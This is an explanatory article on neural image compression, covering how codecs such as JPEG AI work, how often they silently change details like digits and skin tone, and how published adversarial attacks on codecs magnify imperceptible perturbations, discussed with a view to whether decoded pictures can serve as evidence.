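# Adversarial attacks on neural image compression, and whether decoded pictures can be trusted as evidence

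## What does a neural image codec do, and how does it differ from JPEG?

An image codec is a pair of programs. The encoder turns a picture into a small file, and the decoder turns the file back into a picture. Most codecs in daily use are lossy, meaning they discard detail that people are unlikely to miss, so the decoded picture differs slightly from the original. The best known is JPEG, which the Joint Photographic Experts Group introduced in 1992 and whose steps engineers designed by hand. In a neural codec, the encoder and decoder are neural networks, and their internal settings (the weights) come from training on a large collection of pictures.

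Neural codecs can make smaller files than JPEG at the same visual quality, and one of them, JPEG AI, has been an international standard since 2025. At low bitrates, a JPEG picture turns blocky and smeared, so anyone can see that something is missing, whereas a neural codec's output can look clean and still be wrong. Researchers have also shown that small, deliberate changes to the input can ruin the output or even push it towards a picture the attacker chose. These failures hardly matter for holiday photographs, but they could matter a good deal for surveillance footage or a picture offered as evidence.

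### One picture, two pipelines

Hofer and Böhme compare neural codecs with JPEG in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* and find the same three stages in both. A transform rewrites the picture as a different set of numbers, quantisation rounds those numbers, and entropy coding packs the rounded numbers into as few bits as possible.

JPEG cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block separately. The DCT converts the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one fixed wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer. If a coefficient is 37 and its divisor is 10, the encoder stores 4, the decoder multiplies it back to 40, and the error is 3. Fine patterns usually get large divisors, so most of their coefficients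 round to zero, and long runs of zeros take almost no space. The decoder reverses these steps.

A neural codec uses a stack of convolutional layers in place of JPEG's DCT. Each layer slides small filters across its input, with non-linear steps in between, so that after several layers every output number depends on a wide patch of the picture and neighbouring patches overlap. The resulting array of numbers, which the codec will round and store, is called the latent. *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions for JPEG AI. Its encoder handles brightness and colour in separate networks and halves the width and height four times. The example photograph therefore becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, with 160 numbers for brightness and 96 for colour at each position. That makes 1,048,576 numbers, or one per pixel. The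 saving comes afterwards, because many of these numbers are predictable and the codec can skip storing up to 80% of them, depending on the picture.

What remains goes through entropy coding, which gives short codes to likely values and long codes to unlikely ones. An ideal coder uses −log₂ *p* bits for a value of probability *p*, so a value with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a value with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The codec therefore needs accurate probabilities, but a learned latent has no ready-made statistics to supply them. The common solution is a hyperprior, which Johannes Ballé and colleagues introduced in 2018. A second, smaller pair of networks compresses a summary of the latent, roughly how widely its values spread in each region (little in a clear sky, a lot in foliage). The decoder unpacks this summary first and uses it to derive the probabilities for unpacking the rest.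 JPEG AI's decoder also predicts the latent values themselves, and the file holds only the rounded differences from the prediction. For brightness, the decoder predicts in four passes that draw on values it has already recovered.

The finished file is called the bitstream. The decoder recovers the rounded latent from it and runs a last stack of layers, the synthesis transform, which enlarges the grid back to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to produce the decoded picture, called the reconstruction.

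A single JPEG AI file can decode to more than one picture. The encoder and decoder must agree exactly on the probabilities, since any mismatch would garble everything that follows, so the standard prescribes integer arithmetic for that part. Esenlik and colleagues explain that the first version allows small differences between devices in the rest of the decoding. It also defines three alternative synthesis transforms, any of which can legitimately decode the same file. They need about 14,000, 28,000 and 215,000 multiplications per pixel, so that both a cheap phone and a desktop computer can open it.

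### The training loss

Training adjusts the weights of all these networks together to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the example pictures:

*L* = *R* + λ*D*

*R* is the rate, the number of bits that the entropy coder would need for the latent and the hyperprior's summary, estimated from the −log₂ *p* formula above. *D* is the distortion, which measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The simplest choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two pictures. λ is a fixed number that sets the weight of distortion relative to rate. A larger λ gives more faithful pictures but bigger files.

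Rounding complicates training, which works by following slopes. A rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so developers usually replace it during training with a little random noise or a similar stand-in.

In JPEG, a user changes the quality by changing the table of divisors, but in a neural codec the scaling of the encoder's last layer sets the rounding step instead. Hofer and Böhme note that developers therefore commonly train a separate model for every quality level. JPEG AI has four models, trained with four values of λ, plus a scaling mechanism for finer control. The highest-quality model produces files roughly 20 times as large as those from the lowest-quality model.

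### Why decoding need not undo encoding

Without rounding, JPEG's transform, the DCT, is perfectly reversible. It is an orthogonal matrix, so it has a known, exact inverse that works for every possible block, including blocks of pure noise. Orthogonality also means that an error in the coefficients produces an error of the same total size in the pixels.

A typical neural codec has no comparable guarantee. Its encoder and decoder are separate networks, linked only by a training loss that rewards agreement on average over the training pictures. This may guarantee little about other pictures. Suppose that pictures have just two pixels, and that both pixels are equal in every training picture. An encoder that stores the average and a decoder that outputs it twice will score perfectly in training. But given the picture (0.9, 0.1), this codec returns (0.5, 0.5), even though it rounds nothing.

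Real codecs train on far more varied material, but the brightness half of JPEG AI has the same property on a larger scale. It maps the example photograph's 1,048,576 brightness values to 655,360 latent values. A continuous function cannot map a space to one with fewer dimensions and keep every point distinct, so some different pictures must share a latent even before rounding. Training pushes these overlaps towards pictures that rarely occur, but an attacker can search for them.

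### Decoders that add detail

A very small bitstream cannot record every blade of grass in a photo of a lawn. A decoder that minimises squared error does best by producing the average of all the lawns that would fit the data, which is a green blur. People dislike blur, so generative decoders are trained to produce pictures that look like photographs, and they fill in grass that the file does not record.

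Hofer and Böhme describe two such codecs. HiFiC ("high-fidelity compression") uses a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder's loss falls when it fails. CDC (conditional diffusion compression) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the latent. In both, the distortion term is a weighted sum of squared error and a perceptual score that rewards a natural look. The more weight the perceptual score has, the freer the decoder is to depart from the original. Hofer (2026), in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, quotes HiFiC's developers, who conceded that a generator can in theory produce pictures very different from the input. Hofer and Böhme call such a departure a miscompression when it changes the meaning of a detail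 and no attacker is involved.

JPEG AI's decoders are not generative in this sense, because their training loss combines squared error with a structural measure, MS-SSIM, and involves neither a rival network nor a diffusion process. Hofer still found miscompressions in their output.

### Measuring size and closeness

File size is usually given in bits per pixel, the number of bits in the file divided by the number of pixels. One test photograph in Hofer and Böhme's paper takes up 4.1 megabytes when stored losslessly, or 11.90 bits per pixel. HiFiC reduces it to 159 kilobytes, or 0.46 bits per pixel.

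The standard measure of closeness is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 the formula is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the ratio 1/MSE is 10,000, its logarithm is 4, and the PSNR is 40 dB. The typical error is then 0.01 per pixel, or between two and three steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which few people would notice. Each 10 dB drop in PSNR multiplies the squared error by ten. At 20 dB the typical error is 0.1, or about 25 steps, and the damage is obvious.

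PSNR averages error over the whole picture, which is a serious weakness when the picture is used as evidence. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, if 99% of the pixels are perfect and the other 1% are off by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the PSNR is 40 dB. The PSNR is the same when every pixel is off by 0.01, so it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a small area such as a number plate.

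MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity) is designed to match human judgement more closely. It compares small windows of the two pictures for contrast and for the pattern of light and dark, then repeats this on successively shrunken copies. It also compares overall brightness and combines the results into one score, which is 1 for identical pictures. It penalizes small shifts in tone less than PSNR does.

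The choice of measure can decide whether a codec looks good. Esenlik and colleagues compared JPEG AI with the still-picture mode of VVC, a conventional video standard, on a classic set of Kodak photographs. With the smallest decoder, JPEG AI needed 29.8% fewer bits than VVC for the same MS-SSIM, but 25.3% more for the same PSNR-HVS, a variant of PSNR adjusted for human vision. A claim that a neural codec saves a third of the file size, or that an attack has ruined a picture, means little without knowing which measure was used.

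### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, where a change too faint to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. With a codec, the altered input is called an adversarial image, the change is called the perturbation, and the wrong output is the reconstruction.

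An untargeted attack is meant only to degrade the reconstruction, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular result, such as a different digit or face. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, but they are more worrying for evidence because viewers can at least see when a picture has been ruined.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the codec. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the networks' weights and can calculate how each input pixel affects the output, nudge all the pixels in the most damaging direction, and repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and inspect the output. An attacker without the weights can also try a transfer attack, which means building a perturbation on one codec and hoping it works on another.

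Researchers can score an untargeted attack by how much the PSNR between the clean and adversarial images drops after both pass through the codec. If the PSNR is 40 dB between the inputs and 20 dB between their reconstructions, the drop is 20 dB, which means the codec has magnified the squared error a hundredfold. A codec that passed the perturbation through unchanged would score zero.

### Where JPEG AI stands in 2026

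Until recently, neural codecs were research software. The JPEG AI standard could bring them to ordinary devices. The JPEG committee began the project in 2019, called for proposals in 2022 and built the standard from two of the responses, one by ByteDance and one by Huawei.

The standard has five parts. Part 1, the core coding system, appeared in 2025. The profiles, which define what a given class of decoder must support, followed in June 2026 as ISO's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system — Part 2* (2026). The file format also came out in 2026. In mid-June 2026, the JPEG committee's work plan still listed ISO's editions of the reference software and the conformance tests as being in the last stage before publication, though the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the committee's partner in the standard, had already issued the software.

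ISO's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system — Part 1* (2025) specifies the file syntax and how to decode it, but leaves the encoding process out of scope. Anyone may write or train a different encoder, as long as its files follow the standard. The trained weights are free to download. The older JPEG standard also leaves the encoder open, and Hofer points out that such standards guarantee that a file will open but don't prescribe which information from the original survives in it.

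The JPEG committee's overview lists surveillance among the target applications, along with cloud storage and autonomous vehicles. The committee's use-case document, JPEG (2025), names the provision of forensic evidence as one purpose of surveillance systems. The features it lists for this use include high compression, fast coding, machine analysis directly from the latent, and later enhancement such as super-resolution, but not faithfulness of small details. The document's general requirements do include high fidelity, measured by the usual whole-picture scores, and decoders that produce bit-for-bit identical pictures for applications that need them.

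The first version of JPEG AI does not meet that last requirement, exact reconstruction. Esenlik and colleagues write that the developers left it out on purpose, to give device makers more freedom. The committee is now working on it. By July 2026, engineers had converted the convolutional layers of one encoder to integer arithmetic but had yet to convert the remaining components, according to *About Antonio Pinheiro*, a SIGMM Records page that carries the committee's meeting reports. JPEG AI also reproduces letters in screen captures less well than VVC does.

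The committee's overview describes a demonstration on a Huawei Mate50 Pro phone but names no product on sale. Most cameras, including surveillance cameras, still use conventional codecs, typically H.264 or H.265 for video. Even new work on video for machine analysis builds on them. The Moving Picture Experts Group's Video Coding for Machines, which has reached its final draft according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, adds processing before and after a conventional codec. JPEG AI is a format for still pictures, although its file format can also hold a timed sequence of them. The use-case document notes that some surveillance systems save a high-resolution still alongside the video when something happens, and these stills are where JPEG AI is most likely to enter surveillance.

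## Can a neural codec change what a picture shows without any attacker?

A neural codec can change what a picture shows without any attacker, and at low bitrates it often does. Anyone who wants to blame an attacker for a wrong detail in a decoded picture first needs to know how often the codec makes such errors by itself. In 2024, Hofer and Böhme looked for these errors by running photographs from three standard test collections through five neural codecs. They inspected the reconstructions of 552 images by eye, using maps of the pixel differences where necessary, and found that all five codecs had changed the meaning of some details.

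### A number that changed

Their clearest example is a patch of a photograph that contains numbers and covers about 11,000 pixels, or 0.41% of the frame. The upper row reads 2264-7668 in the original and 2254-7664 after compression with the generative codec HiFiC. Two digits have changed, yet all eight are easy to read, and Google's text-recognition service read the same wrong number. In a JPEG of almost the same size (158 kilobytes against 159), the digits are hard to make out, so the viewer can at least tell not to rely on them.

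Such an error would barely lower the PSNR. If the wrong strokes covered 400 of the photograph's roughly 2.8 million pixels, each off by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and every other pixel were perfect, the PSNR would still be almost 49 dB. A training loss that averages over pixels is also insensitive to such errors, and a perceptual score can even be better for a sharp wrong digit than for a blurred right one.

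Compression changed digits in documents before neural codecs existed. Hofer recalls David Kriesel's 2013 discovery that office scanners were swapping digits, for instance printing an 8 where the page had a 6. The scanners used JBIG2, a format that saves space by storing one copy of a character's shape and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears. A bug sometimes matched the wrong characters. Engineers can fix a bug like that once they find it, but miscompressions come from what the networks learned in training, and Hofer knows of no reliable way to detect or prevent them.

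### Kinds of miscompression

Hofer and Böhme's test for a miscompression is verbal. If a person asked to describe a detail would describe the original and the reconstruction differently, the codec has miscompressed it. Their taxonomy then sorts the cases by what happened to the signal:

- **Amplitude:** brightness, colour or fine detail becomes weaker or stronger. In one picture a car's brake lights appear to be off.
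- **Geometry:** something shifts, turns or stretches. In one picture a person's nose and chin point in a different direction.
- **Shape:** an outline changes. In one picture the arrows of a traffic light become round lights, which usually permit drivers to go any way they like.

A separate yes-or-no flag marks symbols, such as digits, wedding rings, logos and religious jewellery, where a tiny change can reverse the meaning. The altered number above would be a shape error with the flag set. Many real cases mix several types, and the paper describes the scheme as provisional.

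Pictures of one large object against a plain background were less affected. The diffusion codec CDC tended to damage text visibly, which is safer than turning it into different, readable text.

Neural codecs can also change details that police use to identify people. Bergmann, Moussa and Riess (2024), in *Trustworthy Compression?*, compressed 200 pictures of fabrics and 60 of tattoos. At the strongest compression, some of the codecs erased a yellow eye from one tattoo. The decoded pictures looked realistic, but at several settings they scored lower than JPEG on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original.

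### How often it happens

The 2024 study showed that miscompressions exist but didn't count them. To do so, Hofer and Böhme (2025), in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, built the SCLIC dataset. They started with 2,491 uncompressed photographs and kept 1,563 that contained details a codec could get wrong, such as people, text, vehicles, buildings or clear shadows. They compressed these with six codecs at two settings, aiming for roughly 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel. Over ten months, three trained student assistants compared 10,828 reconstructions with their originals and drew boxes around 18,019 miscompressions.

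The labellers followed a decision tree. They asked whether an object had appeared, vanished or changed, and whether that affected the picture's meaning. If so, they looked for visible signs that something was wrong. They drew a box if there were none, or if the surrounding area still looked too good for a viewer to expect the change. A museum visitor's purple bag that turned blue therefore counted, because nothing near it suggested another colour. Obviously smeared regions did not count, so SCLIC includes misleading errors but leaves out much of the ordinary damage.

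| Codec | Low setting: average bits per pixel | Images with a miscompression | High setting: average bits per pixel | Images with a miscompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiC (generative adversarial network) | 0.15 | 69.2% | 0.44 | 23.9% |
| JPEG AI | 0.26 | 64.5% | 0.76 | 16.5% |
| STF (transformer) | 0.26 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 25.7% |
| Hyperprior, trained for MS-SSIM | 0.25 | 53.6% | 0.74 | 15.2% |
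| CDC (diffusion) | 0.25 | 49.4% | 0.63 | 20.1% |
| Hyperprior, trained for squared error | 0.27 | 47.4% | 1.08 | 3.2% |

Taking all the codecs together, about 60% of the images at the low setting and 18% at the high setting contained at least one miscompression. The boxes were small: at the low setting they averaged between 41 and 54 pixels a side, in pictures up to 2,304 pixels across.

Hofer and Böhme warn against using the table to rank the codecs. HiFiC has the worst score at the low setting, but it also used the fewest bits. The hyperprior codec trained for squared error scores very well at the high setting, but there it used nearly 50% more bits than the version trained for MS-SSIM. Hofer's dissertation attributes the gap between these two versions to the training measure. At the low setting, however, where their bitrates are close, the gap is only six percentage points, and the labellers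 saw a different half of the photographs for each. CDC's score may also benefit from the decision tree, which ignores text that is plainly ruined.

JPEG AI miscompressed almost two thirds of the pictures at the low setting, although its decoder is not generative and it had about as many bits as most of its rivals. The test used version 0.7 of the reference software with its optional tools switched off. Hofer and Böhme checked a later version in the same configuration and found no new distortions.

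The dataset doesn't label its boxes by type of object, so it is still unknown which contents go wrong most often. In the examples, JPEG AI removed a row of red flags, a bench and a baby, and put an extra antenna on a roof. HiFiC changed a person's eye colour. Even the squared-error hyperprior, at its high setting, made a car's lit brake lights look off. Hofer adds that faces were often distorted, sometimes with a different apparent age or gender.

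These percentages are rough, and they would probably be lower for an arbitrary photo album, because the researchers removed the dullest pictures and told the labellers to draw a box when in doubt. Usually only one person judged each image, and people differ about which changes matter. In a trial with 50 images, all three labellers agreed on whether an image contained any miscompression for 58% of the images. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

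### How viewers explain the differences

Hofer and Böhme (2026), in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, tested whether ordinary viewers see the same problem. In a laboratory, 115 computer science undergraduates each compared twelve pairs of pictures, with the original on the left. They had to imagine that they had posted the original online and that someone else had received the other version. The second picture contained a miscompression in six pairs, was a JPEG in three, and was neurally compressed without a miscompression in two. The remaining pair showed two identical pictures as an attention check. Four groups saw different versions of the 19 scenes, so the researchers could compare versions without showing anyone the same scene twice.

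Students who noticed a difference rated, on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly", whether the difference could cause a misunderstanding, whether it came from deliberate editing, and whether it came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression. The researchers predicted that miscompressions would score higher on the first two questions and lower on the last.

All three predictions held. After adjustment for differences between people and scenes, miscompressions scored 0.98 points higher for misunderstanding, 0.99 higher for editing and 0.71 lower for distortion. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical scatter of the ratings) were 0.86, 0.78 and 0.64. The paper calls the first large and the others moderate. JPEG pictures scored 1.11 points lower for editing and 0.79 higher for distortion. The students recognized JPEG damage but tended to mistake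 the neural codec's errors for edits made by a person.

Some scenes did not fit this pattern. Participants saw little risk of misunderstanding when a red wind sock lost its colour. They also thought a picture of rings had very likely been edited, although it contained no miscompression, perhaps because the codec had smoothed it as a beauty filter would. Smoothness alone may therefore make people suspect editing.

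The researchers picked the study's scenes by hand to show a range of miscompressions, and say that a different selection could have made the effects much stronger or weaker. They also didn't record which difference each student had noticed. The most important limitation is that the students had the original beside the test picture and were told that the two were not identical. Somebody who receives a decoded picture usually has neither the original nor a warning. The experiment measured how people explain an error after comparing two pictures, and gives little evidence of how often they would notice one without a comparison. Even with the original in view, 15% of those who saw a Paris street scene noticed no difference, although people had disappeared from the grass.

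### Skin colour and eye shape in small faces

Miscompressions may affect some groups of people more than others. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine codecs and variants on faces shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They then trained classifiers to recognise features such as skin type, eye type and hair type, and ran them on reconstructed faces from four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian in the test collection. They measured bias as the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups.

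As the bitrate fell, the skin-type classifier got much worse on African faces but stayed fairly steady on the others. Eye type degraded most in Asian faces. PSNR and SSIM were nearly identical for all four groups, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

Some of the measured change in skin type came from classifier error, and some was in the pictures themselves. When the researchers only blurred the original photographs, the classifier assigned a wrong, lighter skin type to more than 30% of African faces. They therefore asked people to label faces as well, using one codec at its lowest bitrate. The annotators' ability to identify the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32%, a smaller drop than the classifier's, and they saw the decoded faces as lighter.

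That check used an extremely low bitrate of 0.02 bits per pixel, at which a face of 4,096 pixels has to fit into about 82 bits, or ten bytes. In a photograph compressed at 0.25 bits per pixel, a face of the same size would get about 1,000 bits if the codec spread them evenly. The bias shrank at higher bitrates, and the human check does not show how large it would be in an ordinary surveillance still.

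Unbalanced training data explains part of the bias. More than 70% of the faces in CelebA, one of the training collections, are white. But training on a racially balanced collection reduced the bias only at medium bitrates, and training on another balanced collection did not help and sometimes made it worse. Even a codec trained only on African faces lightened some of them. Skin colour varies within that group too, and the codec seems to have shifted faces towards the most common shade. A codec trained only on faces with the darkest skin type reproduced that type better.

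Bias also depended on the type of codec, and no design had the least bias on every feature. Diffusion codecs showed the most bias on skin and the least on eyes, and HiFiC showed the reverse.

Qiu and colleagues found that neural codecs lightened skin and reproduced eye and hair types less reliably. The change in skin tone does not always go in that direction, and in one of the SCLIC examples JPEG AI made a person's skin darker. Hofer and Böhme summarise Qiu and colleagues' work more broadly, as finding that African-American faces tend to come out looking more Caucasian, but in the original paper that sentence describes earlier research on sharpening or repairing degraded faces.

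### Fifty rounds of compression

People often edit, upload and forward pictures online, and each step may compress them again. With JPEG, recompressing a picture at the same settings loses little more detail. For example, with a divisor of 10, the first round turns a coefficient of 37 into 40. Since 40 divides exactly by 10, the second round removes almost nothing more.

A neural codec's decoder may not exactly reverse its encoder, so each round of compression and decompression can move the picture a little further from the original. If some part of the error grew by 2% a round, it would be 2.7 times as large after 50 rounds. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, compressed the Kodak test photographs 50 times with Ballé and colleagues' 2018 hyperprior codec and got severe distortions, while JPEG produced nothing similar.

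The models meant for higher quality deteriorated more. Some of the damage closely resembled the damage from deliberate perturbations, and retraining the codec to resist such perturbations greatly reduced it, which suggests that recompression and attacks trigger the same weakness. However, fifty rounds is far more than most pictures go through, and the experiment covered only one fairly old design, so it is better evidence that the codec is unstable than of what happens to a photograph forwarded three times.

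### One file on two machines

A file can also decode differently on different hardware. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and not all processors split them the same way.

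*Streamable Neural Video Compression* (2026) reports such differences even between Nvidia chips of the same generation. Nvidia's software chooses a calculation method based partly on how many processing units the chip has, and different methods can give results that differ in their last few bits.

Even a tiny difference between the encoder's and decoder's calculations can ruin the file, because the two must agree exactly on the probabilities. *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (2022) explains that such a difference can push a predicted value across a rounding boundary. The decoder then looks up the wrong probability table and misreads the current number and all the numbers after it. *Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression* (Pang, Lodhi and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture and a 3D scan that fail to decode correctly when the encoding and decoding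 machines use different Nvidia processors.

In video, errors can also build up gradually because each frame depends on earlier ones. In one example from *JOMP* (2026), the first frame of a basketball clip decodes correctly on a second type of processor, but later frames get steadily worse.

One remedy for the unpacking problem is Pang and colleagues' encoder, which flags values dangerously close to a rounding boundary. Flagging them adds about 1% more data. JPEG AI instead uses integer arithmetic, which gives the same answer regardless of the order in which numbers are added.

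Decoders can unpack a file correctly and still produce different pixels. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) treats correct unpacking and identical pixels as separate requirements, and JPEG AI's first version meets only the first. CDC's decoder can produce different output even on one machine because it starts from random noise. Hofer and Böhme (2024) still found miscompressions when they changed the noise, so the errors did not come only from one particular noise sample. None of these studies tested whether two valid decodings of the same JPEG AI file can differ in a detail as small as a digit.

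## How can an almost invisible change to the input ruin the decoded picture?

The errors described so far happen by accident. An attacker who has a codec's weights can search for inputs that cause far worse errors, and these inputs often look almost identical to ordinary photographs. Changing each pixel by two or three brightness steps out of 255 can badly distort the decoded picture.

Chen and Ma made the first systematic study of these attacks on full-size photographs. Their paper came out in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2023. Later studies still build on its method and its score. Their main attack is untargeted and white-box. They argue that an attacker can get the networks because a standard codec has to be public for files to open on every device.

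### The search for a perturbation

Call the clean picture x and the perturbation n, so that the adversarial image is x* = x + n. The codec turns x into the reconstruction x̂, and x* into x̂*. The attacker looks for the n that solves this problem:

maximise D(x̂, x̂*) while keeping D(x, x*) < ε

D measures how different two pictures are, usually by mean squared error, and ε is the limit on the change to the input. Chen and Ma normally set ε to 0.0001, which corresponds to a PSNR of 40 dB between the original and altered inputs. The perturbation became visible at ten times that limit, but the reconstruction already showed damage at a tenth of it.

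The attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change the picture, because a colour photograph of 768 by 512 pixels has 1,179,648 values, too many to adjust by trial and error. The gradient is a list with one number for each value, giving how fast the damage grows as that value rises. Software computes the whole list in a single backward pass, starting from the difference between the two reconstructions and working back through the decoder, the latent and the encoder to the pixels. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

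Rounding leaves attackers no slope to follow, a problem that also arises in training, and they can use the same remedy. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, describe it as adding a random number between −½ and ½ to each latent value instead of rounding. Sui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, used a smooth approximation that Richard Shin and Dawn Song had devised for attacks on JPEG. It rounds the value and then adds the cube of the rounding error, so 2.3 becomes 2.027. The result is almost a whole number but still has a slope. The attacker then runs the finished image through the real codec, which does round, to check whether the decoded picture is still damaged.

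Chen and Ma call their version the fast threshold-constrained distortion attack. It minimises a loss with two branches:

- If the mean squared perturbation is ε or more, the loss is the mean squared perturbation.
- If it is below ε, the loss is 1 minus the mean squared difference between x̂ and x̂*.

While the perturbation is above the strength limit, each step only weakens it. Once it falls below the limit, each step pushes the two reconstructions further apart, which tends to strengthen the perturbation again. The search therefore stays close to the limit as it looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. The main tests used 1,000 steps for each picture.

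Two older methods, both from research on image classifiers, are useful for comparison. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, however much influence it has. An iterative version takes 16 smaller steps. Both are quick, but this uniform step size makes them coarse. The Carlini–Wagner method sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It minimises that size minus a constant times the damage, and it has to find a good constant through repeated trials of 1,000 steps each.

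On Ballé and colleagues' 2018 hyperprior codec, the iterative sign methods lowered PSNR by 8 to 9 dB. The Carlini–Wagner attack did best when it had enough time, slightly ahead of Chen and Ma's own attack, but it was too slow to produce the many adversarial images they needed to retrain codecs as a defence.

### How large the damage is

For Cheng2020, a codec named, like many in this field, after its first author and year, Chen and Ma measured an average PSNR drop, from inputs to reconstructions, of 18.27 dB. The codec therefore multiplied the squared error by

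10^(18.27/10) ≈ 67

The mean squared error was 0.0001 at the input and so about 0.0067 at the output, which gives a PSNR of 21.7 dB between the reconstructions. A typical pixel was off by two or three brightness steps in the input and about 21 in the output.

The table gives the results for all the codecs on the 24 Kodak photographs, averaged over the quality levels. The input change was 40 dB throughout.

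| Codec | PSNR drop, trained for squared error | PSNR drop, trained for MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 (no hyperprior) | 14.03 dB | 20.55 dB |
| Ballé2018 (hyperprior) | 11.38 dB | 16.45 dB |
| Minnen (hyperprior and context) | 10.39 dB | 14.96 dB |
| Cheng2020 | 18.27 dB | 13.98 dB |
| NLAIC | 10.22 dB | 15.00 dB |
| Weixin2021 | 11.54 dB | not tested |
| InvCompress | 13.03 dB | not tested |

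The generative codec HiFiC, which has its own mixed loss, came out at 13.51 dB. Every codec magnified the perturbation, by a factor of about 11 to 113. In four of the five pairs, the version trained for MS-SSIM did worse. Models for higher bitrates also did worse. Chen and Ma suggest that coarse rounding at low bitrates removes part of the perturbation along with fine detail.

InvCompress magnified the squared error about 20 times, even though its core is an invertible network, in which decoding would exactly undo encoding if nothing were rounded. Chen and Ma suspect that the extra, non-invertible layers on either side of the core are the cause. They also point out that even an invertible decoder can magnify the rounding error.

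### Why crafted noise grows and random noise shrinks

Random noise of the same strength does not cause this kind of damage. Chen and Ma added Gaussian noise, also at 40 dB, and found that the codecs tended to weaken it, as one would expect of programs designed to discard unimportant detail.

A simplified codec shows how both results can be true. Suppose that a picture has 1,000 values and that, for small changes, the codec halves a change in 999 independent directions and multiplies it by 8 in the remaining one. Random noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so its squared error changes by a factor of

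(999 × 0.25 + 1 × 64) / 1,000 ≈ 0.31

The codec removes more than two thirds of random noise added to the input. But an attacker who puts the whole perturbation into the one direction the codec amplifies multiplies the squared error by 64, which lowers PSNR by 18 dB. The attacker can follow the gradient towards that direction, but tests with random noise will almost never reveal it.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each layer in eight codecs enlarged the difference between a clean picture and its adversarial version. A value of 1 means the layer left the size of the difference unchanged. As a check, they tried two unrelated ordinary photographs, which gave values around 1, and a photograph with a copy containing Gaussian noise, which gave values below 1 in most layers. With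 adversarial images, some layers gave much higher values.

The highest came from a decoder layer called inverse generalised divisive normalisation, or IGDN. The latent is a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. The matching layer in the encoder divides each number by a measure of how active the channels are at that position, while IGDN multiplies instead. In a simple one-channel form, IGDN turns a value v into v × √(1 + v²). Moving v from 1 to 2 changes the output by about 3, but moving it from 10 to 11 changes the output by about 21, so the same error has a larger effect when the value is already large.

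Adversarial images produce unusually large latent values. Chen and Ma recorded the range of each latent channel over 10,000 training pictures and called it the safe zone. Ordinary photographs nearly always stayed inside it, while adversarial images produced clear outliers, especially in channels that natural pictures barely use. Few such values occur in training, so the decoder doesn't learn to handle them sensibly.

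The evidence against IGDN is suggestive but limited. The two codecs without it had the smallest distortion in Wu and colleagues' tests. One was STF, the transformer codec from the miscompression counts. Its average rise in squared error was about a twelfth of that of Ballé2016, the worst codec. But these two codecs differ from the others in many other ways. Training matters too. Models of one design trained for different bitrates showed no regular pattern of robustness, which Wu and colleagues attributed to factors such as the random starting weights.

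Their error maps also show that an attack on picture quality usually does severe damage to a limited area. PSNR understates this damage because it averages the error over the whole picture.

### Tests of JPEG AI and newer codecs

Chen and Ma's figures describe codecs from 2016 to 2021. Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, brought the comparison closer to products that people may use. They tested ten codecs with six white-box attacks plus random noise, and ran each attack with four settings. For JPEG AI, they tested three development versions (4.1, 5.1 and 6.1), each in a base configuration and a high one with a more complex decoder. They built the attacks on JPEG AI's core networks, then checked the damage with the codec's additional tools switched on as well.

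JPEG AI was relatively robust, while the diffusion codec CDC did worst. JPEG AI's base configuration was more robust than its high configuration, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Attacks that had succeeded against Cheng2020 had little effect on JPEG AI, though attacks based only on brightness were more effective. Much of the measured damage across the codecs consisted of false colours, and JPEG AI produced the fewest.

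Kovalev and colleagues also report ΔPSNR, but their scores are not comparable with those in the table above. They compare each reconstruction with its own input. If a clean picture comes back at 35 dB and the adversarial one at 30 dB, the score is 5 dB, whatever the size of the perturbation. Chen and Ma's score measures how much the codec magnifies the perturbation.

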